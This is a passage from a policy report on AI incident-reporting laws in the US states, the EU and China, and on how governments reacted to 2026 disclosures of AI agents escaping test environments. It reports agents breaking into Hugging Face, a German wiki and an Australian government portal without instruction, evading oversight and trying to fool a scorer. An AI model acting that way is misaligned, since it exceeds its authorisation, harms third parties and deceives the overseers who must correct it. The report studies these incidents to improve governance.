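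The American fines are small. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is about a millionth of Anthropic's value in June, and far less than the company might expect to lose in market value after admitting a serious incident. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that the fine also applies only to large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model on investors' money would have to report incidents but would face no fine for failing to do so. The laws still have some force beyond the fines, because breaking one would give shareholders and prosecutors useful evidence of concealment.

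A state report contains only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in some cases, whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

### Did the attack on Hugging Face have to be reported?

The three states define a critical safety incident identically. It is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
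- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control.

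Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to the July attack within days of OpenAI's admission. The categories for weights and for loss of control do not apply because nobody was hurt, even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The attack resembles the conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, since agents hacked a company without human direction, but the damage was far less than a billion dollars.

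That leaves deception, for which an event must meet several conditions. One is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to solve their task. METR and Redwood Research have since strengthened the evidence for deception by finding that the agents aimed to fool the scorer. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that a scoring program is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

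The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it, and this condition is probably met. OpenAI was running a test at the time and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. But it had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

The hardest condition is that the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because a break-in with little financial damage falls far short of mass casualties, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible harm somewhat. One could answer that hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack nobody ordered does demonstrate such a risk. Lawyers could reasonably disagree, and the developer's own lawyers would be the first to decide.

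Only California's law was in force in July. If it applied, OpenAI had until about 4 August to send the state a short statement. OpenAI made a public announcement on 21 July, before that deadline, and probably disclosed more than the law required.

The attack on Hugging Face may not meet the European definition of a serious incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* quotes the definition as covering an incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, is probably not critical infrastructure. Investigating the attack and replacing credentials cost the company money, but that is a weak case for serious harm to property. Data protection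 is a fundamental right in the EU, so the attack might qualify if the agents had unlawfully obtained Europeans' personal data.

The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one the company had not released, and the exemption would more easily cover the unreleased model. Any investigator would then have to establish which model was responsible for each action.

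Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that European Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway. So even when a definition is vague, a large possible fine can lead a cautious company to report if in doubt. The American definition is more precise, but the $1 million fine gives a company less reason to be cautious. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout had clearly met the American definition by the end of November.

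### Why these thresholds give little warning

Arnold and Llerena argue that if state laws require companies to report only mass casualties or enormous losses, the government will learn nothing it would not have known already. If an AI model killed 50 people, for example, regulators would hear about it from journalists, hospitals and the police.

The definition would have missed many of the most informative past accidents. Under a comparable rule for other technologies, the 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk would have counted as a catastrophe. The near-explosion of a hydrogen bomb at Goldsboro would not have, because it hurt nobody on the ground, and neither would Petrov's false alarm, which hurt nobody at all. Yet the Goldsboro memo showed that a type of bomb was unsafe to fly, which was important to know before one exploded.

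Suppose one in every 500 escapes by AI agents causes catastrophic harm. A regulator who hears only about catastrophes will miss an average of 499 escapes before the first report arrives. With reports of every escape, the regulator might notice after twenty that several developers had made the same mistake.

If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone was injured as a result. The thieves could run the model without its safeguards, and any injuries might come years later. Arnold and Llerena think developers should have to report the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, even when it has not yet caused harm. They also object to the deception test because a developer often cannot know whether an event was deception, or showed increased risk,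 until someone has investigated it, and a report is supposed to start that investigation.

Neither the state laws nor the EU's provide a way to combine related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act that found this gap. In the case of the fault at Irregular, no official would have had a duty to put the reports together even if each of the four developers had reported its own part.

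A high threshold is fairly easy to apply, and it spares a small state office from hundreds of trivial reports. California's governor had also vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, so legislators had a reason to ask for less. The laws also provide another source of early warning. Large developers must send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries may be more informative than the incident reports, but they cover only what the developer has chosen to assess. An earlier version of California's bill would have made such assessments public.

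New York could lower its threshold in practice without a new law, because its office can write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including requirements for information after a critical safety incident. The reporting sections of the Illinois and California laws contain no such general power.

### The case for confidential reports

Supporters of confidential reporting often point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no system for warning other airlines.

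In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had NASA set up a confidential reporting system. NASA cannot punish pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database. It has received more than two million reports, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt.

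*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes, for pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, technicians and others. It also cites an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Wei and Heim explain that few systems are designed both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people stop volunteering information if it may lead to a fine.

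Security is another reason for confidentiality. In July, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw. Publishing the details before the software's maker had fixed it would have let criminals use it too. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what a report about a compromised AI agent should contain. Their answers included the agent's memory, its tools and permissions, and its messages to other agents. Much of this could contain trade secrets, personal data or passwords. The experts also warned that attackers might target the reporting system itself. Keeping every report confidential would not remove that risk, because a government file of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers.

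Anonymity protects AI companies less than it protects airlines. An anonymous account of a missed altitude will not embarrass any particular airline, because the pilot could be any one of many thousands. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if a summary described agents breaking into a platform for sharing AI models, readers would soon guess whose agents they were.

The state laws have also adopted aviation's confidentiality more fully than its leniency toward those who report. In Illinois, a developer must report to the attorney general, the official who can sue it. The developer would not be fined for the incident itself, but it could be fined for failing to follow its own safety framework, which an honest report might reveal. India's guidelines, by contrast, propose a national AI incident database and deliberately leave out penalties so that companies will report freely.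 Schwab and colleagues found that India was the only one of twenty jurisdictions to leave out penalties on purpose.

Even mandatory reporting depends partly on the developer's willingness to report, because the developer decides whether an event meets the definition. A company that fears the consequences will read the definition narrowly.

### The case for publication

Outsiders learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack because it was public knowledge. Arnold and Llerena describe how academics, policy experts and employees of OpenAI and its competitors analysed it in blogs and social media posts. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, asked how hard the test environment had been to escape, what instructions the agents had received, and how the models differed from those on sale. A state official reading a one-paragraph report might not have thought of these questions, and would have had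 few colleagues to consult.

Publication also warns other possible victims, since a flaw in widely used software threatens everyone who runs it. The state laws let officials pass incident reports to other parts of government but do not require anyone to warn a company at risk. A confidential report to California officials would not have helped Helmut Leitner, who hosts the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to alert the public and vulnerable companies.

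Even other government bodies may not receive all of this information. New York's office can share both incident reports and summaries of internal risk with them. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois cover incident reports but do not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because federal security officials would need to know about a dangerous unreleased model. The final text of New York's RAISE Act exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, so the public does not gain access, although New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says that the act "expands access" to them.

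A report that nobody outside an agency can read also cannot become a focusing event. Under the state laws, officials learn of an incident first, and legislators may wait a long time for an anonymised summary. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's first summary by 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027 but does not require a summary until January 2029. An incident in the Illinois law's first week could therefore stay out of the summaries for almost two years, which is as long as Birkland followed events to see whether they changed policy. By then, victims may no longer be available to interview, and legislators may no longer be alarmed enough to act.

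Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what readers can miss when a company withholds details. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, which saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, published a review in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, though mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and the withheld examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

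Readers of the public version therefore had a better impression of Anthropic's monitoring than the full evidence supported, as Mowshowitz had warned could happen. Redaction does not always have this effect, and METR made no general objection to OpenAI's redactions in the Hugging Face investigation. But readers needed someone who had seen the redacted material to tell them which case was which.

The review is also evidence that complete publication isn't always necessary. METR was able to tell the public that the monitoring looked weaker without publishing the examples, which might have shown a model or an attacker how to evade it.

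### Mixed designs

One compromise is a confidential first notice followed by publication. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company dealing with an urgent incident could send a minimal notice, then a full report once the problem is under control, with trade secrets still protected. Security researchers already work this way with software flaws. Google's Project Zero team normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since 2025, it has also announced within about a week that it has found a flaw, without explaining how the flaw works.

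A similar rule for AI would separate the fact of an incident from its technical details. The fixed date is the important part, because a company can nearly always find more to investigate and could otherwise keep putting off disclosure, as OpenAI did with Australia. A 30-day deadline would have left ample time for the 13 days the Australian government took before its announcement. The company would get an extension only if it could show a regulator that publication was still dangerous.

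Anonymised summaries protect companies better but give readers less information. Arnold and Llerena favour letting developers anonymise and combine some reports, so that a company is not worse off for looking hard for problems. The state laws require "anonymized and aggregated" information, which could mean as little as a count of incidents by type. NASA's database is more useful because it keeps each pilot's account of what went wrong. A developer could describe how an agent got out of a test environment, and what stopped it, without naming itself. Some readers would guess the company, but other developers could check whether their own systems had the same fault.

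Independent auditors can check what a company withholds. From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

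These audits have weaknesses as a way to find hidden incidents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks and public statements, but not the next section, which contains the duty to report incidents. An auditor would still have to check whether the developer followed its own procedure for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and might find an unreported one that way. But nobody has to send in an auditor after an incident. Arnold and Llerena think authorities should have the power to investigate after incidents, because officials often cannot know what to ask until something has gone wrong.

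Aviation separates confidential reporting from public investigation. NASA receives confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Wei and Heim also think that learning from incidents and holding companies to account may need separate systems. For AI, it would be sensible to separate incidents by whether they affected anyone outside the company. A near miss on the developer's own machines could go into a confidential system that published anonymous accounts. If an agent broke into someone else's computer, the developer would tell the victim at once and the public by a fixed date. Developers would be somewhat less candid about the more serious incidents, but victims have a right to know about those, and outsiders are most likely to discover them anyway.

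Under such a system, the public would learn of the most worrying near misses only if the anonymous descriptions were frank. This is a real drawback, because a near miss can also be a focusing event. It may be acceptable if companies would otherwise record fewer near misses, but there is no experience with AI reporting from which to judge how much publication would discourage candour.

### Countries with no duty at all

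Most governments have not faced this choice, because they do not require AI incidents to be reported. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules as they stood on 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States and China. Ten had no requirement of their own to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Of these, France and Germany are covered by EU law, and the other eight had no requirement: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

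The remaining rules are mostly weak. Of the 27 provisions in the study, 19 set no consequence for failing to report. Many are guidelines, plans or unpassed bills, and others apply to banks or government departments. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study had a binding duty in force on companies that provide AI models. No jurisdiction, including the EU, had a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's Code of Practice defines a near miss but lets developers judge whether one is important enough to report. South Korea's voluntary guidance asks financial companies to report when they fear that an AI incident may spread through the financial system, even if it has not happened yet.

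The study covers countries chosen for their importance to AI regulation as large markets, regional rule-makers or participants in international talks, so the share of countries without a reporting duty is probably higher in the rest of the world. According to Fischer and Presta, the United States has no federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts, which leaves the matter to the three states. A developer based outside the EU could still have to report under EU law if it sells its models there. But if its agent damaged a hospital's computers in Chile or Nigeria, no AI law in either country would require it to tell the government.

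## How governments responded to the late disclosures of 2026

Australia had no dedicated AI safety law in 2026, so its government could complain that OpenAI had been slow to report the Medicare break-in but had no deadline in AI law to enforce. The United States had no clear federal duty to report, and the EU's reporting duty was still untested. All three reacted to the summer's incidents, but by early December none had adopted a new binding reporting rule.

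### Letters in the United States

The first American reactions followed an attack that OpenAI had disclosed within a day of learning about it. On 31 July, about 40 organisations and a group of academics published an open letter, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), asking Congress to investigate and to strengthen legal safeguards. They were mostly concerned with the attack itself, and although they complained that OpenAI had failed to notice it for a week, they did not accuse the company of hiding it.

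Ten days later Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions. Five were about whether, when or how the company had told others about incidents, or would do so. Most of the rest were about how the attack had happened and how OpenAI would prevent another.

One question was how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. OpenAI replied on 31 August. According to Casar, it did not answer that question and mentioned activity in May and June only in a footnote, without describing the activity or giving a count. By then OpenAI had known for more than two weeks about the Medicare break-in, which appears to be the kind of event the question covered.

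Casar's second letter, on 2 September, was largely about what OpenAI had withheld, including whether it had told any law enforcement agency about the attack. Two days before Reuters reported the German wiki incident, the complaint had therefore begun to shift from the intrusion to what OpenAI had not disclosed. Casar's party was in the minority in the House and could not force the company to answer.

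Congress already had proposals to work with. A Republican and a Democrat had released a draft bill, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), on 2 June, and the House proposal on Pentagon AI incidents dated from May. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American hacking law is little help when an AI agent breaks into a computer without instructions, because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally entered it without permission.

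### The White House accord

Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the voluntary model-testing framework President Trump had ordered in June gave companies no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. OpenAI said an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. On the day the Axios article appeared, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), but the administration later withheld it.

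On 29 September Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls within the company to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
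- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the other three.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways". In Mascellino's account, no layer includes a report to a victim, a regulator or the public. If the accord had applied in August, OpenAI's board might have heard about the Medicare break-in, but the company could still have waited until September to tell Australia.

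The accord created no legal duties, though its text mentions possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*), but he named no members.

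### Australia's complaints and inquiries

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare break-in after speaking to Sam Altman by phone. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Albanese said that he was extremely concerned about the break-in, that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, and that the way it had given notice was unacceptable. OpenAI had sent the notice to a generic email address.

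His deputy, Richard Marles, concentrated on the intrusion. He was worried because nobody had asked the agent to break in. He said the data was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public.

Most of the government's practical measures also dealt with the intrusion. Officials closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies.

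OpenAI agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a joint parliamentary committee on AI in October, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. The documents showed delays on both sides.

Information Age reports that the incident gave the government "more fuel" to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. The phrase suggests ministers already wanted one. A deadline for reporting incidents would address Albanese's second complaint, but it won't be clear whether the law will include one until ministers publish a bill.

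### The EU's requests for information

Of the three, only the EU already had a binding duty to report in force. In early September the European Commission warned developers to take it seriously. Later that month Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had sent no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

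Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, although the Commission had said on 7 September that it had received a report about it. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI sent information without filing it as a serious incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a website full of agents' messages is not clearly either.

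In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the requests an investigation, as Fischer and Presta did later, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

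Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That accusation would concern the intrusions, whereas the AI Office had objected to how little the companies disclosed. Lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

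International rules hardly changed. At the United Nations in September, Altman and the heads of other AI companies called for regulation, and Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI safety. The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, though this was not a treaty.

### What OpenAI promised

In a podcast published on 28 July, Altman said that OpenAI had "paused training" after it detected the attack on Hugging Face. Casar asked whether the pause applied to every model or only to the prototype involved. OpenAI still released a new model, Astra, in early September.

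OpenAI's promise of a disclosure standard had clearer results. On 5 September, the day after Reuters reported the wiki incident, the company said it was "past time" to define one. It published a framework eleven days later. The framework sets out which kinds of misalignment OpenAI will report, how it will disclose them and what each report will include. It covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety problems internally. This process could prevent a repeat of July, when the leaders handling an alert did not know what another team had seen in May. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it or interpret it narrowly.

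The company also asked for a law that would bind both OpenAI and its competitors. Its post *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) proposed that developers should have to give victims "prompt written notice" when a model gets past another organisation's security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. The post is dated 9 September. That morning in California (10 September in Canberra), OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a break-in it had recorded about four weeks earlier.

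This proposal would probably have covered the Medicare break-in but not the wiki incident, since anyone could edit the wiki and the agents did not have to get past any security controls. OpenAI would still have had no obligation to notify Helmut Leitner, the wiki's host.

OpenAI's apology to Australia on 29 September was mainly for how it had handled the incident after discovering it. In April, Altman had already written to apologise to the people of Tumbler Ridge, Canada, because OpenAI had not alerted the authorities to the suspect in a February shooting that killed eight people there (Fortune, 2026).

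### Did delay strengthen the response?

The table separates complaints about what the agents did from complaints about what the companies failed to disclose.

| Date | Response | Type | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Open letter to Congress | Statement | Intrusion |
| 10 August | Casar's first letter | Questions without legal force | Mostly intrusion |
| 2 September | Casar's second letter | Questions without legal force | Mostly silence |
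| 16 September | OpenAI's disclosure framework | Voluntary pledge | Silence |
| From September | Australian taskforce, review and inquiry | Government investigation | Both |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Intrusion |
| 29 September | OpenAI's apology to Australia | Statement | Silence |
| By October | AI Office's requests for information | Use of an existing binding law | Both |
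| 2027 | Planned Australian AI safety law | Binding, if parliament passes it | Not yet clear |

The wiki incident is the best evidence that silence strengthened the response. The site's operator spent some hours cleaning up after the agents, which was trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI promised a disclosure standard the day after the wiki story broke, and had not promised one in the six weeks after it admitted the attack. The attack probably contributed to the promise, since fewer people would otherwise have cared about a forgotten website.

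Australia's reaction to the Medicare break-in was also strong for an incident that exposed no personal data. But the victim was a government agency, and a prime minister would probably have spoken about it even if OpenAI had reported it the next morning. The delay explains one of Albanese's three complaints and much of the apology, but it less clearly explains the inquiry or the planned law.

Google's case suggests that delay can also weaken governments' response. Its models and Anthropic's each broke into three organisations because of the same fault at Irregular. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins in July, and Google disclosed its own seven weeks later, after a journalist asked. Reports of the EU's requests name Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google. The Commission may have approached Google privately, and Anthropic had by then reported a fourth case, so this single comparison is only suggestive.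 But it fits Arnold and Llerena's warning that candid companies attract more scrutiny.

Complaints about silence mostly led to apologies and voluntary promises, which a company can offer quickly and easily. None of the complaints had led to a binding rule by December, though that may be too soon to expect one. Governments adopted the Chernobyl conventions within five months of the accident, but the EU took almost three years to tighten its supervision of carmakers after the Volkswagen scandal.

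### Other explanations

The number of incidents could explain much of the alarm by itself. Between 4 and 23 September the public learned about the wiki, RubyGems, Google's break-ins and Medicare. The agents had done all of this between May and July, and prompt disclosure would have spread the news over the summer. Because of the delays, all four stories came out in less than three weeks, shortly before the UN met and six weeks before American elections. Delay may therefore have strengthened the response partly through an accident of timing, whether or not anybody resented it.

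New models also affected how governments responded. Lehane attributed OpenAI's support for regulation to Astra's abilities and to evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. He wrote that the company had reconsidered some bills because of a "recent jump in capabilities". A company would rather attribute such support to its technology than to its accidents, but legislators were following the same releases.

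Criminals and foreign states were also using AI to hack, and the open letter of 31 July cited a campaign from the previous year that involved Anthropic's models. These attacks may have made officials more nervous about cybersecurity in general, but they do not explain why the accord mentions models that hack unintentionally, or why Marles stressed that nobody had told the agent to break in.

Election politics probably explains the form of the American response better than the incidents do. The midterm elections were on 3 November, and Republicans faced local opposition to data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted on 17–20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. A voluntary accord let Trump show concern without slowing AI companies down. He already preferred voluntary measures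 before any of the incidents became public. In May he postponed the signing of an earlier policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026).

### Decisions made before the facts came out

OpenAI's agents first got past the company's internet controls on 26 May. On 2 June, Trump signed his order on testing models, the two members of Congress released their draft bill, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's plan to write recent state laws into federal law. It is unclear whether those state laws would have covered the break-ins that followed. OpenAI's policy staff may not have known what their colleagues had seen, and officials outside the company could not have known. Had officials known, they would have had a concrete reason to ask for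 reports of escapes that hurt nobody.

California's legislature may have missed a better opportunity. Its session ended on 31 August, four days before the wiki story. It had passed four bills that OpenAI later endorsed, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's chatbots and the screening of gene synthesis orders. As Lehane describes them, none deals with reporting incidents. He also writes that OpenAI had argued in California for its duty to notify victims. Legislators would have had a strong example if they had known that the company was then withholding news of a break-in at an Australian government agency.

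The White House could take all four main episodes into account, because they were public by the time Trump and the executives signed the accord in late September. Albanese had complained about the delay only days before. The New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed warnings from staff came out on the day of the signing, too late to affect the text. But enough was already known for the accord to include a duty to tell victims, so earlier disclosure would probably not have changed its terms.

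## How China would probably handle a domestic AI incident

All the developers in the main episodes of 2026 were American. If an AI agent at a Chinese company went wrong, the central government in Beijing, the Chinese public and foreign governments might learn of it at very different times. Chinese rules require such news to reach Beijing quickly but restrict how far it spreads from there.

### What the rules send to Beijing

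China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025, and their deadlines are much shorter than the American ones. Once an incident reaches the second-lowest of four grades of seriousness,

- an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, has one hour to tell its regulator and the police;
- a central government or Communist Party body has two hours to tell its own cybersecurity office;
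- anyone else who runs a network has four hours to tell the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

For incidents in the two highest grades, the infrastructure regulator must alert the national authorities within half an hour, and other recipients of incident reports must do so within an hour. The operator must also send a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident. California, by comparison, normally gives an AI developer 15 days to make its first report.

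The measures do not mention AI agents, but they cover harm to networks or data from attacks, software defects and human error, which would include many of the break-ins of 2026. An incident reaches the second-lowest grade if, for example, it causes losses of more than five million yuan (about $700,000) or leaks the personal data of more than a million people. The American state laws set their property-damage threshold at a billion dollars. A near miss would still go unreported in China. The duty to report also falls mainly on whoever runs the affected network, so a developer whose agent damaged someone else's computers could leave the report to the victim, who might not have noticed the damage.

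Separate rules, in force since September 2021, cover software flaws. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a foreign website through a new flaw, the company could therefore warn the firm that wrote the software but could not lawfully explain the flaw to the website's owner.

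In December 2021, the ministry showed how seriously it took early notice of security flaws. It suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a free program used all over the world. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, which is normal practice among security researchers.

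### What the rules keep from everyone else

The state secrets law covers defence, major policy decisions, and science and technology, among other subjects. A revision in force since May 2024 also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if leaked. An official who wanted to keep quiet about an accident at an AI laboratory could probably find a legal ground in either category.

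China's emergency response law, revised in 2024, forbids officials to delay, falsify or omit reports of an emergency, or to stop others from reporting one, and it requires governments to inform the public. It also forbids anyone to make up or knowingly spread false information about an emergency. The police initially decide what is false, as they did in Wuhan when they reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the outbreak that became the COVID-19 pandemic.

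Party propaganda officials and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) send instructions to editors and internet platforms about particular events. These instructions are not public, though journalists have leaked many of them. They can stop a story within hours, without anyone having to show that it is untrue or secret.

Some of these restrictions have loosened. In 2005 the government stopped treating the death tolls of natural disasters as state secrets. A 2006 draft of the emergency law would have fined news organisations for covering emergencies without permission, but legislators dropped the fine before passing the law.

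### Why Beijing may still learn late

Local officials have a strong reason to break the reporting rules, because their superiors judge them partly on whether anything has gone wrong. In 2004 the central government gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths and made it harder for officials who exceeded them to win promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that many provinces reported totals just below their ceilings and very few just above. Some officials were probably adjusting the figures, because better safety would have lowered the totals generally without creating a sudden gap at the ceiling.

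The tainted milk scandal of 2008 had more serious consequences. Six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. On 2 August, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened, the dairy company Sanlu told the city government of Shijiazhuang that its baby formula contained melamine, an industrial chemical. The city did not tell the province until 9 September, after Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owned part of Sanlu, had told the New Zealand government, which alerted Beijing.

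AI companies may find it harder to rely on a friendly city government to help hide an incident, because there are few leading developers, they are well known, and Beijing watches them closely. But cities and provinces have invested heavily in AI, and an official who has promoted a local company would share its embarrassment. A report that has to pass through a provincial office within four hours can also be delayed or altered there.

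### What censors remove

The best-known study of Chinese censorship suggests that censors care less about criticism than about collective action. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts on 85 topics from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. They saved each post soon after it appeared, usually before censors had reached it, and checked later whether it was still online. Censors had removed about 13%.

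The researchers then identified the event behind each of 87 sudden surges of discussion. Censors removed far more posts during surges about protests and other gatherings than during surges about government policy or the news. During a surge about a protest, they removed posts that supported the government about as often as posts that attacked it. One heavily censored topic was the rush to buy salt after the Fukushima accident, when a rumour spread that iodised salt protected people from radiation. The rumour did not criticise the government, but it had sent crowds into the shops.

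The three then ran an experiment, published in *Science* in 2014, because observation alone could not show that the crowds were the cause. They submitted about 1,200 posts of their own to 100 websites. Again, posts about events involving collective action were more likely to disappear, whether or not they supported the government.

In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) challenged the claim that criticism is safe. They pointed out that some of the 2011 discussions concerned policies on which the government had asked for public comment, so it had a reason to leave criticism up. When they excluded those discussions, critical posts were more likely to be censored. Enforcement is also uneven. In *The Limits of Commercialized Censorship in China*, Miller (2018) found from leaked company documents that the social media company Sina Weibo had disobeyed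 16% of the government's orders, partly for fear of losing users to a rival with looser controls.

An agent that escaped from a test environment would not bring people onto the streets, so by the original theory people could discuss it fairly freely. Censors would treat an AI failure that emptied bank accounts or stopped trains more like the salt rumour. But the data are from 2011, and online controls have since tightened under Xi Jinping, so the study is a better guide to what worries censors than to how much they now allow.

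### Two accidents that people could see

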